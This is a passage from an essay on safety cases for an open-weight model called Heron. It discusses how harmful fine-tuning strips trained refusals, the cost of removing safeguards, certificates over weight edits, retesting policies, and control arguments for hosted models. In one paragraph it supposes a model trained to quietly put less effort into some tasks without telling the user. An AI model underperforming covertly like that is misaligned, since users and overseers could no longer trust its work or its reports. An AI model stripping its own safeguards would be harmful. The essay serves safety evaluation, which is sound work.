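The developer may well be right about Heron as published, and could use the same evidence to support hosting it behind a filter. The argument fails at the substitution step, which replaces a claim about derivatives with a claim about the original. That step needs a side-claim that derivatives refuse about as reliably as the original, and the evidence is against it. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions has weakened refusals in several chat models. Jiang and colleagues showed that two models can get the same verdict on refusal even though one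 complies after a much smaller amount of harmful fine-tuning. Testing another 2,000 requests would strengthen only the claim about the original.

The developer can repair the case by replacing the broken step with a claim about stated modifications and a stated budget:

Any modified copy of Heron will score below 60% on a test of practical biology, provided that people have spent no more than $200,000 on that copy by the end of 2028. This applies to copies made by any combination of fine-tuning, quantizing, pruning, merging and directly editing the weights.

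In this version of the formal safety claim, M is the permitted kinds of change, B is $200,000, H is the test score and τ is 60%. The budget includes data, failed attempts and the work of earlier modifiers, because people can build on one another's copies. The claim needs a date because published weights have no natural deployment window. The test should also allow a browser and other common tools.

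To get from this claim to the conclusion that Heron is acceptable to publish, the developer has to support five others:

- The best copies that its own team could make for $200,000 scored below 60%, with room to spare.
- That team was at least as good at modifying the model as anyone likely to try.
- Better methods and tools will not use up the remaining margin before the end of 2028.
- A copy that scores below 60% gives a novice no significant help.
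- People who spend more than $200,000, or who wait until after 2028, will gain little from starting with Heron instead of another model.

Goemans and colleagues point out that their template treats each claim as simply true, and they suggest attaching probabilities. If the developer were 95% sure of each of these five claims, and the claims were independent, it would be only about 77% sure that all five were true.

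### Evidence for the repaired claim

The most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning Heron to be as harmful as the developer can make it and then testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such tests "a crucial step" for open-weight releases, because testing inputs and outputs alone doesn't let auditors assess the risks from modification.

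The type of fine-tuning affects how much a low score proves. Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the task done well. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward in the model's own attempts, so a model that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. It might score badly even though a few good examples would have taught it the task. Reinforcement learning has improved a lot since they wrote this in 2024, so a developer should probably use both methods.

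Worst-case fine-tuning doesn't account for attackers with better data than the testers have, or for later improvements in the software around a model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of an attacking government with a private database of software vulnerabilities. The usual remedy is a margin of safety. Suppose Heron's best modified copy scored 45%, leaving a 15-point margin, and new tools had typically raised older models' scores by 10 points over two years. Only 5 points would then remain to cover better training data.

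Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence but expect them to stop working as models improve. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. This may already have happened in hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI could still make a control argument for a model it hosts, but a developer that wanted to publish the weights of a similar model could not.

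The developer could also measure how much it costs to remove Heron's safeguards. If the only safeguard is trained refusal, the measurement probably won't help, because people have removed refusals from similar models for a few dollars. If Heron never learned the dangerous biology, the cost could be much higher. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on training data, but that is still well within Heron's $200,000 budget.

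Cost measurements also tend to give a maximum for the cost of the cheapest attack, but the safety claim needs a minimum. If an attack works for $5,000, the cheapest attack costs at most $5,000. Failed attacks can suggest a minimum, though a more skilled attacker might succeed for less. Only one person has to pay to remove the safeguards, because others can download the modified copy. If removal cost $50,000 and 1,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would come to $50 each. The cost of an attack also doesn't measure how much harm the modified copy could do.

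Evidence of low marginal risk would support the claim that people gain little from Heron beyond the budget or after 2028. This evidence is most convincing if the developer modifies the rival models in the same way and gives them the same tools. But if the models already available are dangerous, Heron could add little to existing risk and still be dangerous.

For this reason, a developer that relies on a marginal-risk argument should have to do more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has such a rule for its own models. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its models with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the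 board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, instead of only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Developers of open-weight models could adopt the same rule.

### A proof over a limited family of edits

A proof can cover a whole family of modifications, including those that no one has tested. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) gives such proofs for small changes to the output head, the model's final table of weights. The output head turns the model's internal activity into a score for each possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the model's prediction.

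The method selects some of the weights in this table. Anyone may then independently reverse the sign of each selected weight or set it to zero, while all other weights stay fixed. The proof compares the winning token's lead with the largest effect these edits could have on the scores.

For a token k, the edits can change the score by at most

L_k = Σ (largest allowed change in the weight) · (largest activity that the weight multiplies),

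where the sum runs over the editable weights for that token, and the largest activity is taken over all the declared inputs. Let t be the winning token for some input. If L_t + L_k is smaller than t's lead over k, for every other token k, no permitted combination of edits can change the prediction for that input.

For example, suppose every weight is 1 or −1, so reversing one changes it by 2. If the activity never exceeds 0.1, each reversal changes a score by at most 0.2. With five editable weights for each token, the winner can lose at most 1 point and a rival can gain at most 1, so a lead of 3 points is safe. With ten, the edits could close a gap of 4 points, so the proof would no longer apply, although the prediction might stay the same.

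The table gives the main results. The ranges come from two settings for compressing the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Model | Editable weights | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with output weights of two possible values | 50,623 | 23,735 declared contexts | No permitted edit changes any prediction |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 27,550 | New text like the 8,192 passages sampled | At most a 0.22% to 0.26% chance that any permitted edit changes a required prediction |
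| SmolLM2-1.7B | 21,874 | New text like the 8,192 passages sampled | At most a 0.12% to 0.29% chance of such a change |

The GPT-2 result covers 2^50,623 combinations of sign changes, too many to test one by one. The OLMoE and SmolLM2 results are statistical. Eamaz and Soltanalian checked a short continuation of each sampled passage and calculated an upper limit on the failure rate for new passages from the same source. For OLMoE, 4 passages failed in one cache setting and 6 in the other.

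These guarantees cover predictions and loss, not harm. If the declared inputs included harmful requests that the model refused, a proof could show that the permitted edits preserve those refusals, at least when the model always picks its top token. But it would not cover a jailbreak outside the declared inputs. The guarantee also depends on how people run the model. When Eamaz and Soltanalian compressed GPT-2's cache more heavily, some permitted edits became unsafe, and only 38,783 of the 50,623 weights remained certified in all five cache formats.

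This covers very little of what fine-tuning can do. Only about 4 in every million weights in OLMoE are editable under this method, which selects them because changing them has little effect on the predictions. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, and an attacker chooses changes that affect the predictions. A developer also cannot certify each layer of an ordinary network separately and combine the results, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next. Even two copies within the certified family could respond differently to later fine-tuning, as Networks A and B did.

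Cheap fine-tuning removes refusals from current models, so even better mathematics could not prove that they survive it. It might be possible in principle to prove that a model still lacks a capability after a limited amount of fine-tuning. For now, certificates are more useful for accidental faults in stored weights and for limited pruning.

### When to retest a closed model

Closed models also change, mainly because their developers keep training them. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that learns from its conversations with users. After hundreds of conversations with biology professors, it might infer steps toward a weapon it could not have worked out before. The developer of a closed model can test each new version, so the safety case needs a rule for when to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google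 DeepMind, whose policies address how often to evaluate models.

Anthropic mainly follows a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. A new release gets a system card but doesn't automatically require a new Risk Report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research.

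OpenAI relies more on signs that an earlier assessment is out of date. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it updates its report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. The framework's examples are a serious incident, riskier uses or integrations, and further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if their capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

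Google bases its assessments on capability levels, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify those at which frontier models could pose severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and broader assessments, which include an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added another set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

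Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a full reassessment after every change to the weights. This is reasonable, because a full assessment takes a lot of work and many updates are small. But a developer may not know whether an update has materially changed a model without testing the new version. OpenAI partly solves this with lighter tests, which it says it may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. This would be more reliable if OpenAI committed to running them every time.

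A rule based only on increases in capability can also miss changes in how a model behaves. For example, reinforcement learning could train a model to put less effort into some kinds of task without telling the user. If this tendency grew during training, an early test would understate it, so the developer should also test the final version for changes in behavior.

A safety case can state when the model should be retested. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For a closed version of Heron, the developer could write that the case lapses if anyone trains the weights further, gives the model new tools or steals a copy. The developer could then use a quick set of capability, refusal and honesty tests to decide whether a new version needs a full assessment.

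### Fixed weights behind a controlled service

Suppose the developer keeps Heron unpublished and serves one fixed set of weights from its own computers, behind filters and monitoring. Behavioral tests are then mostly enough, because users can reach only the function that the weights compute, and the safeguards limit them further. The developer can make a control argument that doesn't have to cover modified copies, since nobody can make them.

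Prompts that the testers missed remain a problem. Tampering tests can give some warning of them, and the developer can respond after release by improving its filters or withdrawing the model.

Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition of every control argument. The fixed-weights position also assumes that customers will not fine-tune the model and that there will be no new versions. Only some failures of these assumptions require testing modified copies in advance.

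Later versions are the easiest to handle. Each has its own fixed weights, so the developer can repeat the behavioral tests before switching to it. Because the old results don't certify the new version, the developer has a reason to test more often, but not necessarily to test deliberately damaged copies.

Fine-tuning access is similar if the provider tests every customer's derivative before switching it on. But a service with thousands of customers can't fully assess each derivative, so the provider should find out in advance how much damage its permitted fine-tuning can do. Because the provider sets the limits, M and B are much smaller than for an open release, and a good result is easier to achieve.

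Theft is harder to deal with, because the provider can't test or withdraw the thief's copies. Suppose the chance of theft during the deployment window is 1%, and the chance that a stolen copy leads to a catastrophe is 5%. Theft then adds 0.05% to the total risk, half of the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. If the provider published the weights, the added risk would be the full 5%, or 50 times the limit. The 1% and 5% are invented, but the comparison shows why a closed provider can accept worse results from tampering tests than an open one, though it still shouldn't ignore them.

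Anthropic recommends that developers of models that could help create new biological weapons make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. It expects this to require security roughly at SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organization RAND. This is a goal for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting it regardless of what its competitors do.

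The fixed-weights position is therefore sound for a well-secured model as long as the developer serves only a single version of it and offers no fine-tuning. It does not support a later decision to publish the weights. If the developer decided to publish Heron's weights after a year of safe hosting, it would still need the repaired claim and the evidence for it.

### Whether a case can cover enough modifications

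No safety case can cover every modification, since anyone could overwrite Heron's weights with those of a dangerous model. But the developer doesn't have to prevent this kind of replacement. Clymer and colleagues say that an AI system causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. A person who replaces all the weights gets nothing from Heron, so by this definition Heron would not be the cause of a catastrophe that followed.

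This also suggests that the budget should extend to the point where starting from Heron no longer gives an attacker much advantage over using another model or training a new one. If that point is $200,000, the developer can't choose a budget of $500 just because its tests fail above that amount. A small budget might still support a narrower claim, for example that the hospital's ordinary fine-tuning won't bring back dangerous knowledge.

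A more serious difficulty is that testers can't list every modification, even within the budget. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. In their template, developers test the easiest routes to harm first, because a model that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to modifications, since a model that withstands a little fine-tuning may still fail after more. Developers should use the full budget and try several kinds of attack, because TAR resisted some long attacks but failed against others with different settings.

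Outsiders can help find the gaps. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. They draw on a proposal Charles Haddon-Cave made after a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed. He wanted to replace safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on possible failures. For Heron, the outside team could receive the weights, the same $200,000 budget and a bonus for every copy that scores above 60%.

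Even a careful safety case could create false confidence, a criticism that *Safety cases for frontier AI* says has been made of safety cases in other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that none of the work it cites on safety cases for AI alignment has been formally peer reviewed. Buhl and colleagues say nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Goemans and colleagues say open models may need more foresight, because developers can't take them offline. A developer that tries and fails to write the case has still learned something useful, because it can then keep the weights private.
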